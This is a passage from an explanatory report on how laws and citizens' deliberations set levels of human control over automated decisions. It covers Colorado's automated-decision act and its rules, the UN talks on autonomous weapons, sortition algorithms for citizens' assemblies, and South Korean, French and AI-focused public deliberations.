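| First act, May 2024 (never took effect) | An appeal that allows for human review, which the act does not define | Technical feasibility; the applicant's best interest |
| Failed amending bill | The same appeal | No appeal against time-limited decisions, among others |
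| Working group, March 2026 | Human review | Commercial reasonableness |
| Second act, May 2026 | "Meaningful human review and reconsideration", with a definition | Commercial reasonableness |
| Draft rules, August 2026 | The same review within 45 days, by a qualified person who does not use automated tools | Commercial reasonableness, with a list of factors and a presumption in favour of review for the gravest harms |

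The second act defines control much better. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the Senate amended it on 6 May, requires a reviewer with the authority to change the decision and training in how to review it. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, must not "default to the system output", and must have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its result. A clerk who confirms each refusal with a click would not meet these requirements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the same elements in the act that Polis signed.

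The right became weaker, however, on the level of review. A lender can now argue that a review costs too much, so *c* is back in the calculation in the invented example. The legislature did not say how heavily *c* should count, and it did not set a minimum share of refusals that people must review or a minimum time per file. It could have set either minimum, just as the EU set a minimum of two reviewers for biometric matches.

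The act's right to review also applies only after an application has been refused. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, contrasts this with California's privacy regulations, under which people can opt out of some automated decision-making before they know the result. The Colorado approach costs less because nobody has to review successful applications, but people can use the right only if they receive and understand the notice of refusal.

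Legislators also decided whom the law would not cover. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) notes that the second act no longer covers legal services. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant for their insurance business, and the act exempts most healthcare providers from most of its duties. Covered decisions include those about public benefits, but the Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, said in October 2026 that the act does not apply to state and local governments, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reported. The department only encourages them to comply. On this reading, the act gives people a right to ask for human review when a bank's software refuses them a loan, but not when a county's software refuses them a benefit.

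Enforcement is another weak point. A person whose lender ignores a request for review cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he acts, if he thinks the company can fix it. The 6 May text set aside $46,190 for the Department of Law, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time post. With that budget, the department could probably investigate only a few complaints. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on the cases he brought and the 60-day periods he offered, which should at least show how often the state acts.

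### What the legislature left to the attorney general

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027, and allows him to clarify when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Coloradans elect their attorney general, so he is more directly answerable to voters than a standards committee is.

People have rights under the act only if an automated tool materially influenced the decision about them. The tool's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or constraining the options. This definition covers what Boudreaux calls agenda control, as when a recruiter sees only the applicants a tool ranked highest.

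In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible tests for when an automated tool influences a decision enough for the act to apply. For example, a loan officer might see a low credit score from an automated tool, read the applicant's payslips and bank statements, and refuse the loan. Under the first test, the act would apply unless the score's effect was trivial. Under the second, it might not apply if the other documents played a much larger part in her decision. A law firm writing on its blog, Byte Back (2026), thought companies would find it easier to escape the act under the second test.

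Both options presume that a tool influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a matching result, but the company can rebut this. Under the first option, it could show that the officer recorded her own judgement before she saw the score. This gives companies a reason to keep people in control, because a lender that makes its officers decide first avoids the duties on notices and reviews. Its applicants also get a human decision from the start. However, a lender could achieve the same legal result with paperwork that only looks like independent judgement.

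The department kept the presumption in an interim draft of 6 October, after reading more than sixty comments. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a tool that scores candidates for promotion. The draft presumes that the score influenced the decision even if the manager interviewed every candidate and read every file.

The August draft also specified how the right to review would work. The reviewer should be independent of the person who made the original decision wherever feasible, know enough about the subject, and be free from pressure by managers. The draft barred reviewers from using automated decision tools. This rules out having one system check another while a person signs the result, but it might also rule out a tool that catches errors people miss. Companies would have 45 days to complete a review, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s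 Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026).

The August draft listed factors for judging whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the size of the harm and whether it can be reversed, the company's size and capacity, and the availability of qualified reviewers. It presumed that a review is reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. For those cases, the department took a position on how to weigh *a*, the harm of a wrongful refusal, against *c*, the cost of a review. For most loans and jobs, it listed factors without weights, so two lenders could still apply the same list and reach different answers.

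Business and advocacy groups both objected at the hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but he replied that this promise would not bind it later. He also complained that the department had published no estimate of what the rules would cost. That is a strong point, because it is hard to say which reviews are commercially reasonable without some idea of their cost. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

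The department adopted its rules in November. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, they specify when a company may decline a request for human review and cover decisions about existing loans and debts. A regulator therefore set the grounds for refusal, which may affect applicants more than any other part of the right to review. The attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion on the rules, which become final twenty days after publication.

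### A lawsuit before the first review

A court could still block the whole scheme. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the first act, claiming that parts of it violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case. Much of the dispute concerned the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the second act removed, so EPIC thought some or all of the claims might no longer matter.

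The case has already affected enforcement. The attorney general and xAI jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, and the judge's order also covers any act that replaced the first one during the 2026 session. Under the order, the attorney general may not pursue violations that occur earlier than fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine expected xAI to file that request by 11 June. By late November the deadline had moved to 28 days after the adoption of the final rules, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), and it was uncertain whether xAI would file at all. If it does, lenders could owe applicants a human review from 1 January 2027 while the state has no power to punish lenders that refuse.

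The law could therefore change again before anyone knows how well it works. No reviews have yet taken place in Colorado under either act, so the case provides no evidence on how many wrongful refusals reviewers would catch. It does show that a legislature can define a right and who holds it, but leave others to decide how often people can use it.

### When one state can block a rule

A majority was enough to change the law in Colorado, but governments trying to agree on human control over weapons have not been able to decide by majority.

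A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates the weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where. That person controls the start of the operation but perhaps not the individual attack, so governments have to decide how much control over the attack is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

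The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement, whereas a disputed European standard can move forward by majority vote.

At the review conference of December 2021, most governments wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference agreed only to spend ten days in 2022 considering proposals and possible measures.

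Support for an agreement had grown by the time the next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A group of government experts had also reached consensus on elements of a possible text, without deciding whether it would be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

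The compromise gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate used the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are understandable, since the experts now have a mandate to develop an international instrument, which they did not get in 2021, but the UN Secretary-General had wanted governments to finish a binding one by the end of 2026.

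The consensus rule makes a treaty harder to agree on but could make it more effective, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. A ban without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave some of the most important military powers free to ignore it. A text they accept might restrain more weapons than a stricter one they reject. In 2021, Human Rights Watch proposed writing a treaty outside the convention, as governments had done for landmines and cluster munitions. Willing states could then set a high level of human control without waiting for the rest. But the United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty, and they might stay out of this one too. If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, its supporters will again need the consent of the governments that refused to negotiate one in 2026.

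## How a citizens' assembly reaches a recommendation

Members of a citizens' assembly vote on its recommendation, so one member can't normally block it, as one state can block a weapons treaty. In that role, members don't answer to a government, party or employer. Their recommendation usually has no legal force, so its effect depends largely on whoever requested it.

### From the question to the hand-over

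*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that civil-society groups start many assemblies, but public authorities increasingly commission them. The commissioner usually writes the question and sets the budget and timetable. For a human-control target, the wording of the question could determine what the members are able to choose. If a parliament asks only whether people refused a loan by software should have a right to human review, the members can recommend a principle, but somebody else will have to choose the level. For the members to choose the level, the parliament would also have to ask what share of refusals a person should review and who should pay.

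The organisers invite thousands of people at random. They may draw addresses or dial random telephone numbers, as recruiters in France have done. They may first draw a limited number of towns and then draw residents within them. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) examines the selection of towns with data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. Typically 2% to 5% of those invited volunteer. A second lottery picks a panel of a few dozen to a few hundred people from the volunteers.

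Members meet for several days, often over a number of weekends, and are usually paid. They first hear evidence. If the topic is refused loans, they might question a bank, a consumer lawyer, an engineer and someone a scoring system had turned down. They then draft recommendations in small groups, where a facilitator tries to stop confident speakers from taking over. Other groups read and amend the drafts. Lawyers or officials may also check whether a draft could work, which is useful but gives them a chance to weaken it.

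Finally, the whole assembly votes on each recommendation, often by secret ballot, and hands the commissioner a report with the results. Some commissioners promise a reply by a set date. In Ireland, two assemblies led to referendums in which voters approved same-sex marriage and the legalisation of abortion.

### Why some volunteers have better odds than others

Organisers select the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery, a method called sortition. Not everyone accepts the invitation, and some groups, such as graduates, tend to accept more often than others, so organisers set quotas to make the panel resemble the population.

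Suppose that 100 people volunteer for 20 places, and 80 of them are graduates, in a country where half of adults are graduates (the numbers are invented). A plain lottery would give each volunteer a 20% chance, but graduates would fill about 16 of the 20 places. A quota of ten graduates and ten non-graduates would match the population but make the odds unequal. Each graduate would have a 12.5% chance on average, and each non-graduate a 50% chance.

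A second quota, for ten younger and ten older members, makes the problem harder. Both panels in this table satisfy both quotas.

| Volunteers | Number in the pool | Places on panel A | Places on panel B | Chance of a place if the panel is built like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older graduates | 60 | 0 | 5 | 8% |
| Younger graduates | 20 | 10 | 5 | 25% |
| Older non-graduates | 15 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
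| Younger non-graduates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

Panel A looks balanced on each trait, but it excludes the older graduates, who are most of the volunteers. Earlier selection software risked similar exclusions because it picked people one at a time and aimed mainly to find any panel that met the quotas. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such algorithm on the volunteer pools of ten real assemblies in Europe and North America. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, typically people with several over-represented traits. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places. Equal odds would have given each person a 6.4% chance, but the person least likely to be selected had at most a 0.03% chance.

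Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, first makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as the quotas allow. It then raises the second-lowest as far as possible without reducing the lowest, and continues upwards. It starts with a small collection of panels that meet the quotas and works out the fairest lottery among them. It keeps adding whichever panel would improve fairness most, until no other panel would help, and then draws one panel from the resulting lottery. In the invented example, LEXIMIN would choose panels like B. It couldn't seat a sixth older graduate, because the two quotas together require one younger non-graduate for every older graduate, and only five younger non-graduates volunteered.

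In the pool of 1,727, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected to 2.6%. Across all ten pools, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what equal odds would have given. The organisers of an assembly in Michigan used the result to hold a public draw. They numbered 1,000 possible panels from 000 to 999, let each volunteer see how many panels included them, and chose the winning panel by drawing three digits with lottery machines.

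But giving younger non-graduates a 100% chance leaves the lottery open to manipulation, because an older graduate could raise his chance from one in twelve to 100% by lying about his age and education. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) traces this weakness to LEXIMIN's lack of any limit on high chances. The opposite rule, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible, often leaves many volunteers with no chance, so later algorithms try to control both the highest and lowest chances. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) gives up the aim of equal chances and picks the most random lottery that the quotas permit, so organisers have to justify only the quotas.

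None of these algorithms can select people who never volunteer. Quotas match the panel to the population only on traits that organisers measure, so a non-graduate who gives up several weekends to discuss loan software may still differ from most non-graduates in her interest in politics or trust in government. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), by Flanigan and colleagues, proposed a mathematical correction, but they later wrote that its assumptions don't fit current practice. A simpler remedy is to add quotas for opinion or experience. The organisers of South Korea's pension deliberation balanced their panel by people's existing views on reform, and an assembly on human review could reserve places for people whom lenders had turned down.

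### When members drop out

Dropouts can unbalance a representative panel before its first meeting. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) compared dropout rates across 22 Canadian assemblies and three American ones. Members were more likely to drop out if they were young, had little education, lacked stable housing, or belonged to an indigenous group or a racial minority. Some people in these groups would have an obvious stake in a rule on refused loans or benefits.

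Organisers usually keep alternates in reserve. Some select a whole duplicate panel, while others invite extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their algorithm uses these estimates to simulate many possible sets of dropouts, then picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. Combinations of traits matter because an alternate who restores one quota can upset another. In the invented example, all five younger non-graduates are already on panel B, so nobody of the same age group and education could replace one of them. A younger graduate would restore the age quota but leave the panel with eleven graduates.

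This method came closer to the quotas than simpler rules did on data from real assemblies, and with fewer alternates, even though some of the estimated dropout rates were probably wrong. It assumes that members drop out independently of one another. That is reasonable when a child is sick or a babysitter cancels, but not when a snowstorm keeps everyone from the same region at home. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes choosing the original panel so that it can withstand dropouts without alternates.

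### Assemblies and deliberative polls

Members of an assembly draft recommendations together, whereas participants in a deliberative poll, such as the one on Colorado's AI act, only fill in questionnaires. A poll is better for estimating what the public would think if it had time to study a question, especially if the organisers also survey a control group. Private answers also reduce the pressure to agree with other participants. But participants can choose only among the answers on the questionnaire. If it offers human review of every refusal or of one in twenty, a participant who wants review on request can't vote for it, whereas an assembly could write it into the draft.

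Both South Korean cases below were closer to deliberative polls, although journalists called the reactor panel a "citizens' jury". France's climate convention was a full citizens' assembly. The three cases concerned energy, pensions and emissions, so they help show whether lay people can choose a level at all, but only indirectly how they would choose a level of human control over AI.

### Two reactors and a yes-or-no question

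Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after pledging to halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The reactors were about 30% complete, and the developers had reportedly spent $1.4 billion. Moon's government appointed a committee to put the decision to randomly selected citizens. The state-owned operator suspended work for three months and expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

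According to Participedia, a database of public participation, the committee invited 500 people, 478 came to the orientation in September, and 471 took part in the final vote in October. The participants received a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear power, and each side of the dispute wrote a chapter arguing its case.

In the final survey, 59.5% favoured finishing the reactors and 40.5% favoured cancelling them, a gap well outside the 3.5-point margin of error. The committee's head said that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views (Jung, 2017, The Korea Times). Finishing the reactors needed no new law. Moon accepted the result, although it went against his pledge, and asked his supporters to do the same.

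Power Magazine reported that 53.2% of the same participants wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power overall, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted it to rely more. Wanting less nuclear power is consistent with finishing the two reactors, since the country could still build fewer later. The participants chose a direction, but nobody asked them what share of electricity should come from nuclear power.

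### A pension rate from a list of two

South Korea's 2024 pension deliberation came much closer to setting a level. The state pension has two main settings. The contribution rate is the share of earnings that workers and employers pay in, and the replacement rate is the pension after forty years of contributions, as a share of average earnings.

| Stage | Contribution rate | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
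| Existing rules in early 2024 | 9% | 42%, due to fall to 40% by 2028 |
| Expert committee's two options, late 2023 | 13% or 15% | 50% or 40% |
| Stakeholders' two options, March 2024 | 13% or 12% | 50% or 40% |
| Citizens' majority choice, April 2024 | 13% | 50% |
| Law passed in March 2025 | 13%, in steps until 2033 | 43% from 2026 |

A special committee of the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, commissioned the exercise and chose the topics. It convened 36 representatives of workers, employers, the self-employed, young people and pensioners. Two stayed away. The other 34 worked from drafts by a panel of experts and settled the options at a three-day workshop.

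*Determinants of Preferences for Pension Reform Objectives* (Han and Oh, 2025) describes how the organisers surveyed 10,063 people by dialling random numbers, then picked 550 to match the population by sex, age, region and opinion on reform. The participants studied at home for three weeks and met for four days of debate and questions to experts. By the last survey, 492 remained. Among the 438 people whom Han and Oh analysed, the average score on a ten-question test about pensions rose from 4.1 to 7.6.

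At the start of the assembly, 44.8% of participants preferred the cheaper pension plan, 36.9% preferred the more generous one and 18.3% didn't know, according to The Asia Business Daily's *56% of Citizen Delegates Support Income Guarantee*. At the end, 56.0% chose the generous plan and 42.6% the cheaper one. Participants also voted on narrower questions, such as whether to raise the upper age limit for compulsory contributions from 59 to 64 (80.4% in favour) and whether to give parents more pension credit (82.6% in favour).

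Parliament passed a reform in March 2025 by 193 votes to 40, with 44 abstentions. It adopted the citizens' contribution rate of 13% but set the replacement rate at 43%, three points above 40%, whereas the citizens had wanted 50%. The US Social Security Administration's *International Update* (2025) shows that the law also expanded credits for childbirth and military service, as the citizens had wanted, but kept contributions compulsory only up to age 59.

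The participants could clearly choose between two sets of numbers after studying them. It is less certain that 50% was the level they most wanted, because nobody offered them 43% or 45%. They also couldn't vote to keep the contribution rate at 9%, so although almost all of them picked a plan with higher contributions, they may not have supported an increase.

### A target that French citizens could not change

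President Emmanuel Macron announced France's Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after months of protests that began over a fuel tax. His government asked 150 people chosen by lottery how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The members could propose measures but not change the target. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, they had instrument independence but not goal independence, like the Bank of England. They met from October 2019 to June 2020 and adopted 149 proposals.

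The members still had to set numerical limits when choosing the means. They wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours. Parliament's Climate and Resilience Act of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which allowed many more flights to continue. The members also wanted to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres per hour, which would have affected millions of drivers. Macron rejected the lower speed limit, along with a tax on dividends and a new preamble to the constitution.

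Unlike the South Koreans, the French members wrote their own numbers and didn't avoid unpopular ones. But they worked towards a goal that politicians had already set. Similarly, a government might give an assembly on human review a limit on uncorrected wrongful refusals and ask it to decide how often people should check files. The government would then have made the main judgement about values by setting the limit.

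### Who writes the options and the briefing

Citizens did not choose a headline level from an open range in any of these cases. The pension case shows how much can depend on the people who narrow that range. The Asia Business Daily's *Pension Reform Proposal with Numbers Presented* reported that the expert committee's cheaper plan for the pension fund had paired a 40% replacement rate with a 15% contribution rate. The version citizens saw had a contribution rate of 12%. Kim Tae-il, a professor of public administration, told The Korea Times (2024) that just keeping the existing replacement rate would require a contribution rate of at least 16%.

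It is hard to say which side this change helped. A rate of 12% made the plan more attractive to anyone worried about paying more now. But it also meant the fund would last until 2062, only a year longer than under the generous plan, so participants had less reason to accept a smaller pension to extend the fund's life.

Bringing in stakeholders was an attempt to stop experts from setting the options alone. Another way is to let citizens add options. At a South Korean pension event in August 2026, organisers used AI to analyse participants' written opinions and produce a fourth plan on the spot, The Asia Business Daily reported. One of the experts called it a modified version of an existing plan with a different level of state funding. An overloaded system also caused confusion. A simpler method would be to poll participants on their preferred number, then report the median and the spread.

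The briefing can matter as much as the list. Support for the generous pension plan rose from 36.9% to 50.8% between the first and second surveys, after participants had studied at home but before their first debate. This was almost three-quarters of the total shift, although some participants had dropped out between the surveys and a parliamentary election had taken place. The study materials may well have influenced the result more than the debates did.

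Critics objected to how these materials handled the long-term deficit. Parliament's budget office estimated that by 2093 the generous plan would add 702 trillion won to the cumulative deficit, while the cheaper one would reduce it by 1,970 trillion. The organisers treated this comparison as expert opinion rather than basic information. A member of the organising committee replied that the materials did include yearly data on what future workers would have to pay. The complaint still has some merit, because participants who saw that the fund would run out a year apart under the two plans could easily have missed how much the deficits would differ afterwards.

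The organisers recruited equal numbers of experts from each side to prepare materials and answer questions. This guards against a one-sided briefing, but it may teach people to see a question as a contest between two camps. Han and Oh found that after the deliberation, income, sex and type of job no longer predicted support for the more generous approach, but political ideology did. Each step towards the progressive end of a five-point scale raised the odds of that choice by about 60%. Han and Oh suggest that the opposing experts, or party conflict outside the deliberation, may explain ideology's role. They couldn't separate the two explanations because they had no comparison group of people who didn't deliberate.

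A panel on human review would face the same difficulty if lenders and consumer groups each supplied half of the experts. Organisers could add specialists with no declared position, let members call their own witnesses, and have both sides check a common set of figures before the first session. The reactor sourcebook partly did this by putting the facts and each side's case in separate chapters, but somebody still had to decide which claims counted as facts.

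### When governments drop the result

Moon could carry out the reactor decision quickly because it was a single choice his government controlled. The pension result needed a majority in parliament, and it arrived on 22 April 2024, about five weeks before that parliament's term ended. The parties immediately disagreed about the result's status, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Regarding the Public Deliberation Committee's Investigation Results*. Yoo Kyung-joon, the ruling party's lead negotiator on pensions, said the citizens' plan would make the system worse. No reform passed before the term ended.

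The 2025 law set the replacement rate at 43%, a compromise between the parties. It could also be defended as a compromise among the citizens, since more than two-fifths of them had wanted 40%. But 43% was closer to the minority's position than the average of the two options weighted by their votes, which was nearly 46%. Legislators had no duty to follow the citizens' vote, and they didn't explain in the law's text how much weight they gave it.

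A promise made in advance may not prevent this. Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected three and let ministers and parliament weaken others. Unlike the South Korean panels, the convention met again, in early 2021, to assess the government's response. Its members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account. The assessment had no legal effect, but it let members say publicly which changes they did not accept as their own.

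## What public deliberations on AI have said about human control

The South Korean and French panels showed that citizens can choose between numbers, and even write their own, but those panels dealt with energy, pensions and emissions. Organisers in several countries have also asked groups of citizens about AI. Most of these groups wanted people to stay in charge, but no organiser appears to have asked how much control people should keep, and no group appears to have named a level.

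| Exercise | Participants | Time | Question or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | Four days over two weekends | Members chose their own issues within the subject of AI |
| Irish health jury, September to December 2024 | 24 | Six online sessions and a weekend | Should Ireland increase the use of AI in health care? |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | Online group discussions and sessions with experts | How should AI agents be used, and where do users see the most value in them? |
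| Belgian panel, spring 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | Develop a vision for the future of AI |
| Australian health jury, March to April 2023 | 30 | Fifteen days online and three in person | Under which circumstances, if any, should AI detect or diagnose disease? |

The Irish question was about the amount of AI, which is different from the amount of human control. A hospital could double its use of AI and still have a doctor check every result. The Australian question came closest to asking for limits, since "under which circumstances, if any" invites people to set conditions or refuse altogether. The jurors welcomed AI in clinics provided that strong governance was in place, according to Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*

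### Whom the organisers reached

The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. They wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 volunteered for four days of meetings, and a weighted lottery picked 40 of them. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that people with a university-level education made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. The lottery therefore corrected for graduates' greater willingness to take part.

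Nine in ten people never answered the survey, and their absence could not be corrected for. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some who felt they didn't know enough about AI. That is a drawback for any panel on human control, because people who know little about AI may still be turned down by a bank's software.

Ireland's jury came from a narrower pool, the people who applied. IPPOSI, a platform of patient groups, scientists and industry, received more than 500 expressions of interest and 371 detailed applications. It drew 24 jurors at random to match census data on gender, age, location, ethnicity and education, according to *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025).

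### "Never replacing" people

The Swiss members spent their first day on an introduction to AI and a discussion with two members of parliament. On the second day they heard from more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the third day they cut these to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human and AI-made material, and responsible practices. They drafted proposals on the fourth day.

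Human control over decisions was not one of them. It appears in the preamble, which the organisers based on members' closing remarks: "The participants do not support AI making decisions in their place". Members therefore wanted to limit AI systems' capacity to decide autonomously. They also did not want AI used in every area of life, and wanted everyone to be able to choose whether to use it.

The proposals include a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and an independent audit body. The organisers count 20 proposals, but their English translation lists 19, none of which limits the decisions an AI system may take. The EPFL AI Center nevertheless describes the proposals on its web page, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, as centred on "meaningful human control", among other aims. One could defend this description because a federal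 office or an audit body might later enforce such control, but the proposals do not specify, for example, whether a person must review refused loans.

In the exit questionnaire, the members reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted public authorities to regulate its development strictly. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% didn't know.

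Irish jurors made human control central to their verdict. They believed that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them", The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reported. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), the Belgian panel's first priority was for AI to help people at work without replacing them, and the panel adopted its report almost unanimously.

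This principle is hard to apply, even though it is easy to agree with. Suppose two radiologists read every scan at a hospital, and the hospital replaces one of them with an AI system. The remaining radiologist works alongside the AI and makes the final decision, but the AI has replaced the other. Jurors who all voted for the principle could disagree about whether the hospital had broken it.

People may also disagree about which humans should have control. In *Community perspectives on health AI*, which describes several community deliberations, one participant asked, "who's controlling the people that's controlling AI?" A rule requiring a hospital manager to approve an AI system's decisions would keep a human in control without giving patients any say.

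### Conditions for using AI

The Irish jury also made recommendations that a hospital could act on. It said patients should have a right to know when AI is involved in their care and should, "where feasible, be given the choice to receive diagnosis or treatment without AI involvement" (TechCentral.ie, *Citizens' jury calls for regulation in AI for healhcare*).

This is the closest any of the groups came to a target for a public service. It would let patients make a decision that would otherwise belong to the hospital. But much depends on "where feasible", as it did with the similar phrase in Colorado's first act. A hospital that stopped employing enough doctors to read scans unaided could truthfully say that care without AI was no longer feasible. To prevent this, a health service would have to state how much capacity hospitals must keep for patients who decline AI, and the jury doesn't appear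 to have suggested an amount.

Jurors accepted less than the maximum human control in some cases. They accepted automatic enrolment of people's health data for training AI, as long as people receive clear information and can opt out. IrishHealthPro's *Calls for a regulator to oversee AI use in healthcare* (2025) reported that jurors also supported the early use of low-risk, high-quality tools with human monitoring.

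The industry-wide forum was a deliberative poll on AI agents. A national sample from each country discussed the agents in small groups and questioned experts on an online platform. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part as partners, which gives them a reason to listen and possibly some influence over the forum. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became open to riskier uses with safeguards for privacy or user control, "such as requiring approval before finalizing an action".

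Neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the percentages before and after the discussion, so they don't show whether a large majority or only a minority would accept an agent that handles medical or financial tasks subject to final human approval. Both summaries also group this approval with privacy protection, so the effect of approval alone is unclear.

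Final approval gives a user less control than it may seem to. If someone asks an agent to invest her savings, it might compare forty funds and recommend one. She can refuse that fund, but she never sees the other thirty-nine, so final approval would not prevent the agenda control Boudreaux describes. She would have more control if the agent had to show her several funds and explain why it rejected the rest.

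The forum's result is also hard to apply to decisions about other people. The investor approves an action that affects her own money, but when a bank employee approves an agent's recommendation to refuse a loan, the refusal harms the applicant, who isn't the user. A rule that users must approve high-stakes actions would give the applicant no say, whereas a right to human review would at least let her have the refusal reconsidered.

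The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, helped with the forum and also asked the public about agents in its Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the questions as how much leeway agents should have and how to trade off convenience, speed and efficacy against privacy and oversight. More than a thousand people took part, and the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that they were cautious about AI acting independently for them. This caution is a reason to limit how independently agents can act, but it gives little help in deciding what the limit should be.

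### Four principles, six conditions and no levels

The groups' statements fall into three types, depending on how much they leave a rule's author to decide. A principle states what people value. A condition is something that must be true when someone uses AI, and an inspector could check whether it was met. A measurable level adds a quantity, such as a share of decisions or a time limit. The table covers statements about people's say over AI's decisions or over whether to use AI at all.

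| Exercise | Principles | Conditions | Measurable levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly | Limit AI's capacity to decide on its own; do not use AI in every area of life | Everyone can choose whether to use AI | None |
| Irish jury | AI works alongside people and never replaces them | Early tools are low-risk and people monitor them; patients know when AI is involved; patients can choose care without AI where feasible | None |
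| Industry-wide forum | Prefer agents for low-risk tasks | Users approve high-stakes actions; people know when they are dealing with an agent | None |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The Swiss entries come from the assembly's full report, but the others come from published summaries, so the Irish jury's 25 recommendations may include further conditions. Sorting the entries also involves judgement. For instance, the Swiss wish for a choice about using AI is general enough that it could be called a principle.

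The groups that discussed AI weren't asked about levels of human control, so their results don't show that citizens can't set them. Even the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's Colorado poll was about an act that set no such level. The Irish jurors were willing to be specific when they thought it useful. For example, they wanted a national strategy on AI in health care by the first quarter of 2026.

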